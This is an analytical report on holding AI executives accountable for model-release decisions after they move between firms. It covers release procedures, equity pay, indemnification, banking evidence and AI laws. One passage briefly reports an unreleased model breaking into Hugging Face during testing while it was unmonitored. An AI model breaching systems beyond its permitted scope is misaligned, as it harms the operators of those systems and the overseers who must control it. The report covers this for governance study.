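# Keeping safety accountability attached to decision-makers who move between AI firms

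## Who decides to release an AI model, and what happens when they leave

A release decision is a decision to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model available to a company's staff, its customers or the public, including the choice of safeguards. A handful of senior people at each leading developer make these decisions, and they change jobs often. The harm from a bad decision can surface long after they have left. Criminals may need months to get around a safeguard, and investigators may need even longer to trace an attack to a particular model. The detection lag is the time between a decision and the discovery of the harm it caused.

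Suppose an executive approves a release at firm A, leaves for firm B after 12 months, and at month 30 investigators find that the release caused serious harm. Firm A can no longer dismiss her or cut her next bonus. Firm B could do both, but it had no part in the release and wanted to hire her. Banks, engineering firms and other hazardous businesses have long faced versions of this problem. To hold people accountable after they move, they use pay deferred for years so that the firm can still cut it, clawback of pay already handed over, rules that name one person as answerable, employment records, professional licences, and debarment, which is an official order that bars someone from a role at any employer. Whether any of these could work for AI depends first on how AI firms make release decisions and how they pay the person who makes them.

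### Sign-off

Developers largely write their own release procedures, though laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish a version of them. These procedures usually appear in a safety framework, a company document that lists the dangerous abilities a model might have (such as helping to make a biological weapon), sets thresholds for them, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model crosses one.

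An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff test the model and compile the results in a report. A Safety Advisory Group uses the report to judge whether the model has reached the High threshold, where it would significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, or the Critical threshold, where it could open a new one. If the model has reached either threshold, staff also report how the harm could come about, which safeguards would stop it, how well each one works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but it does not make the decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk, and can do so without the group's participation. The same person appoints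 the group's members and chair. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it has put at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

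The procedure is also changing. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the rewrite to Astra's test results and to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Since then the company has argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires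 a model to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

More paperwork should help anyone who later has to reconstruct a decision, but it may still get harder to work out who made each judgement. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior people inside existing teams are each responsible for a subject.

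Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its release process in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the July 2026 version, staff draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk assessment and any resulting release plans, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Each report must also discuss whether certain internal deployments since the last one still seem reasonable. The policy's governance section doesn't address the pay of the two decision-makers or what happens if one of them has left by the time a decision looks bad.

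A board's power depends on who elects it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to list its shares, the trust will elect a majority of directors, and the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets these terms to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

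### Moves between firms

Safety leaders have moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on keeping future systems under control, resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness. Some people also return to a firm they left. Barret Zoph, who ran the stage of OpenAI's training that shapes how a finished model behaves, left in September 2024, co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

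Commercial leaders have also moved through licensing deals. The buyer pays a start-up for the right to use its technology and hires the founders and much of the staff. The start-up keeps its customers, contracts and legal liabilities. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection AI, whose chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. The press put the price at about $650 million. Britain's competition authority later decided that hiring a team this way could count as a merger, but it allowed the deal.

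Google's deal with Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, closely resembles the case of the executive at firm A. The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, went back to Google in August 2024. In October a Florida mother sued Character.AI, Google and both founders personally over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself that February after months of conversations with one of the chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the founders were answerable.

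These are prominent cases, so they don't show how often decision-makers leave. They also include nobody who had the final say at OpenAI or Anthropic, where Sam Altman and Dario Amodei remain chief executives. At the large firms, the problem therefore mostly concerns people below the chief executive: designated deciders, safety officers, and those whose assessments the chief executive relies on. At start-ups, it also concerns chief executives.

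### Pay

AI leaders are paid mostly in shares. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei received $18 million for 2025, most of it in stock and options. His salary doubled to $1.4 million in July 2026. The board has also promised him and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the holder meets a condition. For some units the condition is staying at the company, and for others it is the stock-market listing. Neither condition depends on how a model behaves after release. The annual figures also exclude most of the founders' wealth, which is in shares they already own, so a rule that cut only yearly pay would have little effect on them.

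Promised pay or shares vest when they become the person's own. Start-up grants traditionally vest over four years, with nothing in the first 12 months and regular instalments after that. Competition for staff has weakened this convention, and OpenAI dropped the initial waiting period for new hires in December 2025.

Suppose firm A gave its executive shares worth $16 million on the day of the release, vesting in equal monthly parts over four years. If she leaves at month 12, she keeps $4 million and forfeits $12 million. She forfeits the same amount whether the release was careful or reckless, and firm B will probably cover the loss with a buy-out, a payment for what a recruit gives up by leaving. At month 30, firm A has nothing left to withhold from her, whereas it would still hold $6 million of her unvested shares had she stayed. An executive who leaves is therefore less exposed to this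 sanction than one who stays to deal with the consequences.

Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said Altman was exaggerating, that only a few senior people had offers on that scale, and that these were not simple cash bonuses. Even on Bosworth's account, a new employer can offer enough to outweigh most pay penalties that an old one could impose.

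People used to stay at private companies partly because they could not sell their shares, but that has changed too. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of stock to investors, years ahead of any listing. Anthropic's prospectus provides for existing holders to sell shares alongside the company in the offering. Once someone has sold their shares, their old employer needs a contract term or a court order to get the money back.

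AI firms have written terms that apply to people after they leave, but not to hold them accountable for safety decisions. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers threatened to take vested equity from departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. When journalists published the terms, Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never used the power, and withdrew it. Anthropic is creating a class of voting stock for employees, who lose it if they join a competitor, regardless of what the models they released have done (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). The stock carries no economic rights, so they lose votes but no money.

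### Why sanctions stop at the company

Limited liability means a company's owners can lose only what they invested. It does not protect an officer from claims over her own wrongdoing, which is why the Florida plaintiff could sue two founders by name. Most plaintiffs still focus on the company because it has more money, because it is liable for what its employees do at work, and because it is usually easier to show that a product caused harm than that one person's carelessness did.

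OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, as responsible for meeting the Californian and European rules. The appendix assigns release decisions to the chief executive "or a person designated by them".

When someone does pursue an individual, the company usually pays. Indemnification is a company's promise to cover its officers' legal costs and, where the law allows, their penalties. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Rijo notes that the contracts it filed with its prospectus include indemnification terms. Delaware law lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, settlements, judgments and fines if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was not working against the company's interests. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was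 unlawful. If the company sues her, or shareholders sue on its behalf, the company may generally cover her legal costs but not the damages. An executive who followed the safety framework, trusted her testers and turned out to be wrong would normally qualify. Unless the company has provided otherwise, the cover continues after she leaves.

Directors' and officers' insurance fills some of the gaps. One part of a standard policy pays individuals directly when the company cannot, for instance because it is insolvent. Insurers usually refuse to pay once a final court ruling has established fraud or deliberate crime, and many exclude claims for bodily injury, which could matter a good deal for AI.

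Without these protections, few capable people would accept a post in which they could lose their house over an honest misjudgement, and those who did might block every release, including useful ones. But when an executive moves from firm A to firm B, firm A must still honour its promise to pay her lawyers but can no longer discipline her by ordinary means.

### Five questions for any instrument

An instrument meant to correct this has to get past several separate obstacles, and the following questions take them one at a time.

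1. Does it name a person? A fine on the company falls on shareholders, and a duty on "leadership" falls on nobody in particular. Anthropic's policy gets as far as two posts. OpenAI's allows a designee, so an investigator would need a record of who held that role on the day of the release.

2. Does it survive departure? Dismissal, a smaller bonus and the loss of unvested shares all depend on the executive still being at firm A, and in the example that ends at month 12.

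3. Does it bind the next employer? Firm B may know nothing about the release, or may know and hire her anyway, and it can refund whatever she lost. An instrument binds firm B only if firm B must check something before hiring, or if someone can forbid it to employ her in that role or to make good the penalty.

4. Does it last as long as the detection lag? A three-year window would cover the example with six months to spare and miss a harm that surfaced at month 40. Nobody yet knows the typical lag for AI. The Florida lawsuit came within a year of the death, but thieves who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) might wait several years before using it.

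5. Who can trigger it? If only firm A's board can, the board will notice that a finding against its former executive is also evidence against the company in every pending lawsuit. If she was a founder who still controls votes, it may be slower still. A regulator, a court or an injured person has less reason to hold back, but each of them first has to find out who approved the release, and the records that would show it belong to firm A.

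## The argument that changing employers weakens restraint

The case for making penalties follow an executive to her next job is partly that it would be fair to the people her decision harmed, but mostly that it would change her behaviour beforehand. Harm from a release often appears late, while the rewards come early, so she can leave before the harm appears and avoid the penalties. She therefore takes more risk than she would if she had to stay. Each step of this argument is plausible, but some have much better evidence than others, and most of the evidence comes from banks.

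### How long harm takes to surface

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), makes banks hold back part of their senior risk-takers' bonuses because misconduct and risk failures "can often take some time to be discovered" (*Remuneration reform*, 2024). The PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) reports that 70% of the bad outcomes it examined came to light within four years of the individuals' decisions, but fewer than half within three.

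These figures measure the lag from the date of the decision, which is the right starting point for holding a decision-maker to account. They include only discovered outcomes, so the true share within four years is probably lower. Parts of the industry thought the lag was shorter. One respondent to the consultation submitted data from a selected set of firms where many problems had emerged within three years.

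The closest figure for AI measures delay from the start of the harm, so it leaves out the time since release. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases. Where both dates were known, the database's date for an incident fell a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of cases ranged from 5 to 485 days. Nobody has measured the additional time between the release and the start of the harm.

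Even the 117 days may be too short. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that the databases pick up sudden, alarming events more readily than slow harms such as growing dependency on a chatbot. Because reporting is mostly voluntary, the counts also depend on whether and how quickly someone notices and reports a harm, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to securities filings.

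Some failures do surface quickly. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports median detection times of 2 to 120 hours for several classes of AI failure, and months for the slowest class. The paper covers only 36 real incidents, and in 19 of them no monitoring alert went off, so people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

After a harm is discovered, someone must also connect it to a particular model. Allmendinger and colleagues found 3,828 incidents of malicious use, and for 1,706 of them the records list no company as the AI's provider or deployer. An executive who approved one of those models has little reason to fear a penalty, however long it lasts.

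### Early rewards and easy exits

Many financial products pay well for years and then fail. The seller of a credit default swap, which insures a lender against a borrower's default, collects premiums from the first day and loses heavily only if the borrower defaults. Similarly, a model release brings revenue and publicity within weeks, which can raise the value of the executive's shares long before anyone knows whether the safeguards hold.

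Executives also change employers more than they used to. *Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2016), an economic model of risk-taking and job moves, cites the economist Carola Frydman's finding that 70% of top American executives in 1940–67 spent their whole careers at one company, compared with only 30% in 1990–2003. Once an executive leaves, the old employer has little hold on her. In an earlier draft, Acharya and colleagues treat it as a fact of employment law that a firm has no claim to what a manager earns from anyone else.

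### What the executive stands to lose

Suppose firm A will pay its executive an extra $1 million if the model ships before a rival's. Shipping early means skipping some tests, which raises the chance of serious harm by 10 percentage points. If the harm comes to light while firm A can still reach her pay, firm A cancels it. Her expected loss from shipping early is

p × F × A

where p is the added chance of harm, F is the share of harms found while her pay is still within reach, and A is the amount within reach.

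If she stays for four years and AI harms surface as slowly as banking ones, F is 0.70. If A is $6 million, the value of her unvested shares at month 30 had she stayed, her expected loss is 0.10 × 0.70 × $6 million, or $0.42 million, less than half the reward. To make her indifferent, firm A would need to be able to take about $14.3 million from her. So pay is too weak a restraint even on someone who never leaves, and leaving weakens it further by cutting F.

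| When she leaves | F | Expected loss if A is $6m | A needed to match the $1m reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays four years | 0.70 | $0.42m | $14.3m |
| After three years | 0.50 at most | $0.30m at most | $20m at least |
| After 12 months | 0.15 (assumed) | $0.09m | $66.7m |

The British figures give no rate for one year, so the 0.15 assumes that just under half of the problems surface within three years, at an even rate. At that level, even certain harm would cost her only $0.9 million in expectation, so shipping early would not lower her expected pay, however great the danger.

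Fixing A at $6 million is a simplification, because the number of her unvested shares falls every month. At month 12 she has $12 million unvested. With that figure, her expected loss rises to $0.18 million, and the added chance of harm would have to exceed 55% before the threat to her pay outweighed the reward. She loses the $12 million by leaving, but that loss does not depend on how careful the release was.

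These sums leave out other reasons for restraint. Most people fear a large loss more than its expected value suggests, and most would care about the victims. They estimate only how much restraint comes from pay that an employer can cancel, which is almost none for someone planning to leave within a year.

### A model of managers who move

The popular version of this argument is older than the AI industry. Acharya and colleagues opened a 2015 presentation of their work with a newspaper columnist's remark that, according to cynics, nobody bought Mexico's 100-year bonds "thinking further away than their next job move". Acharya and colleagues' formal model leads to a similar conclusion by a different route.

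In the model, many identical firms, whose owners are indifferent to risk, compete for managers who dislike it. The managers have no savings and live on each period's wage. At most half of them are talented, and nobody knows which ones, including the managers themselves. A firm can give a manager a routine project, which pays the same on average whoever runs it, or a skilled project, which does well under a talented manager and badly under anyone else.

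In one of the paper's numerical examples, a skilled project earns 3 under a talented manager and 0.5 under an untalented one, while a routine project earns 1. Four managers in ten are talented, so a manager of unknown ability earns 1.5 on average from a skilled project. That is more than a routine project earns, so every firm starts its new managers on skilled projects.

If managers cannot change firms, each firm learns who is talented when the first projects finish. In the second period it keeps the talented managers on skilled projects and moves everyone else to routine ones, which raises average earnings to 1.8. It can pay every manager 1.8 because the talented cannot leave, so their surplus subsidises the others. The managers like this arrangement because it insures them against turning out to be untalented.

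Firms can't provide this insurance when managers are free to move. Rival firms will offer 3 to any manager whose first project shows they are talented, and the old firm can then pay the rest only 1. A manager who stays until the results come in therefore has a 40% chance of earning 3 and a 60% chance of earning 1.

The manager can also leave before the results come in. Someone else then finishes the project, so its outcome is weak evidence of his ability. In the example, there is a 20% chance that the outcome depends on his talent, and otherwise it is luck. If the project succeeds, his next employer puts the chance that he is talented at 52% and pays him 1.8. If it fails, the estimate drops to 32% and the wage to 1.3. His average wage is only 1.5, but the gap between the two wages is much smaller, and a sufficiently cautious manager will prefer to leave early.

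Moving reduces production because all managers who move get skilled projects again, including the 60% who are bad at them. Average earnings stay at 1.5 when they could have risen to 1.8. Acharya and colleagues note the irony that the more managers dislike risk, the more risk the economy ends up taking. In a version of the model without a final period, managers move only while their reputations are middling, because those with very good or very bad reputations have little to hide.

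No single firm can fix this. A firm could withhold pay from anyone who leaves early, but managers would rather join a competitor that doesn't, so no firm in the model offers such a contract. According to the 2012 draft by Acharya and colleagues, deferring pay doesn't help either, because the results of an abandoned project don't show whether the manager who started it deserved the money.

The model gives less support to the argument about AI executives than its conclusion suggests. Its managers have done nothing wrong, and they move to delay the discovery of their ability, not to escape punishment. Acharya and colleagues say that the extra risk arises "not from moral hazard but from inefficiently slow learning", moral hazard being the temptation to take risks when someone else will bear the losses. Managers who were indifferent to risk would never move. If managers knew their own ability,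 the talented would stay to prove it, and leaving early would not hide the others' lack of talent.

The model therefore does not cover an executive who knowingly skips tests for a bonus. It better fits a newly promoted head of safety testing who does not know how good her judgement is and moves on before anyone finds out. In the model, the more an unfinished project's outcome reveals about the person who started it, the less that person gains by leaving. If a firm recorded who approved each release, and on what evidence, moving would do less to hide poor judgement.

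### What bankers do when other banks are hiring

In *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk*, Kecht and Schneider (2026) consider a banker who gains privately by knowingly checking borrowers less carefully. His bank can't observe this, so it threatens to dismiss him if a loan defaults. An offer from another bank weakens that threat because he can leave before the default. The bank also dismisses fewer people, because replacing bankers is expensive and dismissal now deters less.

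To test this, the study measured bankers' job prospects by hiring at other financial institutions where their bank's senior staff had former colleagues, since that hiring did not depend on the bankers' own bank. When it rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), the bank's lending to riskier companies grew 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points faster. Interest margins did not rise to compensate, and the borrowers later suffered worse downgrades.

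Kecht and Schneider matched individual bankers to the loan contracts they had signed. Bankers whose borrowers deteriorated were normally more likely to lose or leave their jobs, but an equally large improvement in job prospects offset 80% to 86% of that effect. The extra risk came mainly from younger bankers, who move more often. It was smaller after states made it easier to enforce non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a rival. Among 140,000 financial advisers, better job prospects were also associated with more misconduct and a lighter career penalty for it.

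This is the best evidence that an easy exit changes behaviour, and it concerns people who had not yet left. If AI works the same way, counting departures will understate the problem, because a standing offer from firm B is enough to weaken restraint. But the effect on lending was modest, at 2.1% to 4.0% of the normal variation in its growth. The causal claim also assumes that hiring at connected banks affects a bank's lending only by making it easier for its bankers to leave. Kecht and Schneider controlled for several other possible routes, including the connected banks' own lending, but cannot rule out every one. The finding may not carry over to AI, because bankers make many similar loans that visibly default or don't, while an AI executive may approve a handful of releases in her career.

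### Reputation

An executive's name does follow her. If future employers pay less to someone with a bad release behind her, formal penalties may be unnecessary.

Asset management offers some support. In *Career Risk and Market Discipline in Asset Management*, Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio tracked 1,948 professionals and found that top managers whose funds closed after persistently poor results lost an average of $664,000 a year in pay. Mid-level staff suffered no lasting damage, and neither did top managers whose funds had performed normally before closing. This suggests that the job market penalized the people in charge for poor performance.

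Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Do labor markets discipline?*, compared senior bankers who had packaged American home loans into securities with similar colleagues at the same banks. The two groups kept their jobs, won promotions and found outside posts at similar rates. Even the mortgage bankers who had signed deals with high losses and high rates of misreporting suffered no visible setback.

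Part of the difference may be that a fund manager's results are public and easy to compare with those of other funds, whereas the mortgage deals failed across the whole industry at once. AI releases look more like the mortgage deals, but responsibility for them is even harder to trace, because outsiders rarely learn who approved a model, while the mortgage bankers signed the documents.

If reputational penalties worked, they could still deter more than cancelled pay. Suppose our executive would lose $664,000 a year for ten years, or $6.64 million in total, once the harm came out, even if she had left firm A. With p at 10% and F at 0.70, this adds $0.46 million to her expected loss, compared with $0.09 million from the pay she puts at risk by leaving after a year. The total is still only about half of the $1 million reward. Kecht and Schneider's results also suggest that career penalties shrink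 when employers compete hard for staff, as AI companies are doing now.

### Founders who stay

The argument about leaving hardly applies to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who still run OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders also tend to hold large stakes in their companies, and those stakes would lose value in a disaster.

But a stake gives its owner a financial reason to prevent only harm that costs the company money. American securities law requires listed companies to describe the risks that matter to investors, and Allmendinger and colleagues compared those descriptions with what later went wrong. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 62% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but before only 1% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. A founder can stay for life and still have little financial reason to prevent harms to society.

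Some founders also leave, as Character.AI's did. Those who stay still rely on testers and safety officers who may leave within a year or two. The argument about job moves therefore covers only part of the problem at the largest companies, where the chief executive's incentives need a separate remedy.

### The case for free movement

One response would be to stop people moving between firms. Acharya and colleagues consider taxing managers who switch jobs or capping their pay, and either would restore the best outcome in their basic model. They also explain why stopping movement could be a mistake.

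In their basic model, managers have no good reason to change firms. In an extension, some managers start at a firm that doesn't suit them, discover this during the first project, and can find one that does. Acharya and colleagues show that if bad matches are common enough, free movement leaves managers better off than a ban, even though free movement still hides some managers' lack of talent. They add that tying people to an employer gives the employer power over them, and that capping the pay of the talented may discourage people from acquiring skills.

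These drawbacks would be serious in AI. Researchers carry knowledge of tests and safeguards from one company to another, and a company that treats safety badly should find it hard to keep its staff. The law also limits restrictions on changing employers. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements, and companies can't simply agree not to recruit from each other. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle an employee lawsuit over such agreements.

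Kecht and Schneider's result on non-competes suggests that restricting movement reduces risk-taking, but by making every employee more dependent on the firm, including those who never approved anything dangerous. A penalty attached to a dangerous decision would fall on the person who made it and leave everyone else free to change employers.

### Resigning in protest

Some people leave because they think their employer is taking too much risk. Jan Leike gave this reason when he left OpenAI in 2024. A good outside offer makes it easier for them to object. A safety officer who could quickly find another job can refuse to endorse a release that they might otherwise approve under pressure.

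The evidence from banking may not apply to safety officers. The bankers in Kecht and Schneider's study gained from laxer checks, so a weaker threat of dismissal let them take more risk. A safety officer may instead face dismissal for resisting a chief executive who wants an early release, and weakening that threat could make her more cautious. Nobody has tested this for AI companies. The effect probably depends on the job, since an employee whose bonus depends on the launch is in a position closer to the banker's.

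Any penalty for leaving would fall on both an executive who resigns because firm A ignored her warnings and one who approved the release and took a better offer. Both already forfeit the same $12 million in unvested shares. Firm B might compensate the second more readily, since companies don't always welcome a recruit who has publicly criticised her last employer. A penalty for approving a reckless release would spare the executive who objected, provided firm A had kept a record of her objection.

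## What AI law and company rules now require of individuals

The AI safety laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed place duties and penalties on the company that develops the AI. An executive who approves a release faces neither under these laws, whether she stays at the company or leaves. The main US federal bill is similar, except for one clause that could send a person to prison. Families who blame a chatbot for a death have instead sued under ordinary injury law, and several have named Sam Altman as a defendant.

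### Three state laws

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois then used the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws cover frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

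Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The framework must cover "internal governance practices", but the company need not disclose who approves releases, and no officer has to sign. The penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply to "a large frontier developer", and only the attorney general can sue for them.

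SB 53 gives safety staff the right to sue an employer who retaliates against them for reporting a danger, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This creates evidence of which warnings reached them and when, which could matter years later.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The version the legislature passed that June required a large developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The replacement text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops that requirement and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million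 and $3 million.

New York's new text requires a large developer to give an office in the state's Department of Financial Services the names of three contact people for official inquiries. If the developer is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. New York will therefore keep track of some people after they leave, but they are owners, who may never have approved a release.

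The office needs no new legislation to ask for more, such as who approves each release, because the filing must contain whatever information the office requires. The department already requires the top executive and the chief information security officer of each financial firm it supervises to sign a yearly statement on compliance with its cybersecurity rules.

The Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person" was responsible for a catastrophe, and its definition of a person includes individuals. Firm A could therefore blame the executive who left, although nobody could use the Act to penalise her.

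Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the act's requirement for a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states has. The auditor must assess whether the developer has designated senior staff to carry out its framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Audits start in 2028. An auditor could criticise firm A for not making clear who is responsible, but any penalty would still fall on the firm.

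### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it has no power to fine the provider's officers. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there, but the representative can be a company, and its job is to keep documents and deal with regulators.

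A voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the law, goes further. Under its safety chapter, a company should make members of its management responsible for the risks of its models and assign the work of overseeing and checking them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused. The code sets no penalty for the people a signatory makes responsible.

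A separate part of the Act, which the EU is still phasing in, does require a signature. It covers high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. For each high-risk system, the provider must draw up a declaration that the system complies, giving the signatory's name and job, and keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator would know whom to question during that time, but the Act makes the provider, not the signatory, responsible for compliance.

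### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July with support from both parties. Most of its penalties would apply to developers, at up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Large developers would have to register, name three contacts and hire an auditor, whose yearly audit would cover the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the safety framework.

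The bill would require personal certification from the people who check the developer, but not from the developer's executives. The lead auditor would have to certify the results of the yearly audit. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation, whose lead partner would certify at least every six months that its report was accurate and that it had no conflicts of interest.

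The exception is that individuals could be punished for breaking emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Anyone who wilfully broke such an order, or wilfully directed someone else to, could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation and ten years in prison.

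If the Secretary suspended firm A's model in month 6 and the executive secretly told staff to keep it running, moving to firm B in month 12 would not protect her. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they would still have time when investigators found the harm at month 30. Firm A normally could not pay her fine, because Delaware's indemnification test excludes someone who had reason to think her conduct was criminal.

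Without an order, though, approving the release would not be a crime under the bill, however careless she had been. An order also depends on the Secretary spotting the danger while it is imminent, and in the example nobody spots it for two and a half years.

The bill would require developers to send incident reports to the Department of Commerce. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so an employee who knowingly made such a statement in a report could face prosecution.

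The bill would also block new state requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. But it blocks obligations on "artificial intelligence developers", which it defines as entities. A state that put duties on individual executives might be able to keep them if the courts read the clause literally.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is what the administration calls AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

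The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the other three. Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no legal force, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

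The leaders signed the accord in their own names but made promises for their companies. Its text, quoted at length in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), includes the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It names no officer who would answer for a failure and sets no penalty. If Brockman left OpenAI, the commitment would stay with the company.

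*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors' findings.

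The board committee's minutes, if it keeps any, could still help someone later investigating a release, because they would show what the safety team reported and who overruled the team. But the accord does not require the company to give them to anyone.

| | Must name an officer? | Must an officer sign? | Can it penalise an individual? | After she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | No duty |
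| New York RAISE Act | Contacts and large owners only | No | No | Large owners listed for five years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor checks for designated staff | No | No | No duty |
| EU AI Act | Only under the voluntary code | Only for high-risk uses | No | Signed declaration kept for ten years |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Contacts; auditor checks for designated staff | No, but auditors do | Yes, for wilfully defying an emergency order | She can still face prosecution |
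| White House accord | No | Leaders signed the accord itself | No | No duty |

### A bill to limit liability

Illinois has also considered moving in the other direction. In February 2026, five months before the state adopted SB 315, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it.

The bill would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol, followed that protocol before the release, and published a report on the model. Critical harms are at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human.

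The bill appeals to developers because a company that had done what the state asked would know that negligence claims from one catastrophe could not bankrupt it. But each developer would write its own protocol, and the bill provides for no outside audit of its quality. A company that set undemanding tests could easily follow them. People injured because the tests were too weak would then have to prove recklessness, which usually means showing that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

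The bill's effect on our executive is uncertain. It defines a developer as a person or organisation that has trained a frontier model, which fits firm A much better than her. Read literally, the bill would protect the company but not her, so plaintiffs who could not win against firm A would have a new reason to sue her. She would argue that the protection extends to people acting for the company, and firm A would usually pay her lawyers.

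### Suing the person

An officer who changes jobs remains liable for harm she personally took part in or directed. The time limit for an injury case usually runs from the injury or its discovery, not from the release, so a long delay in detecting the harm does less to protect her.

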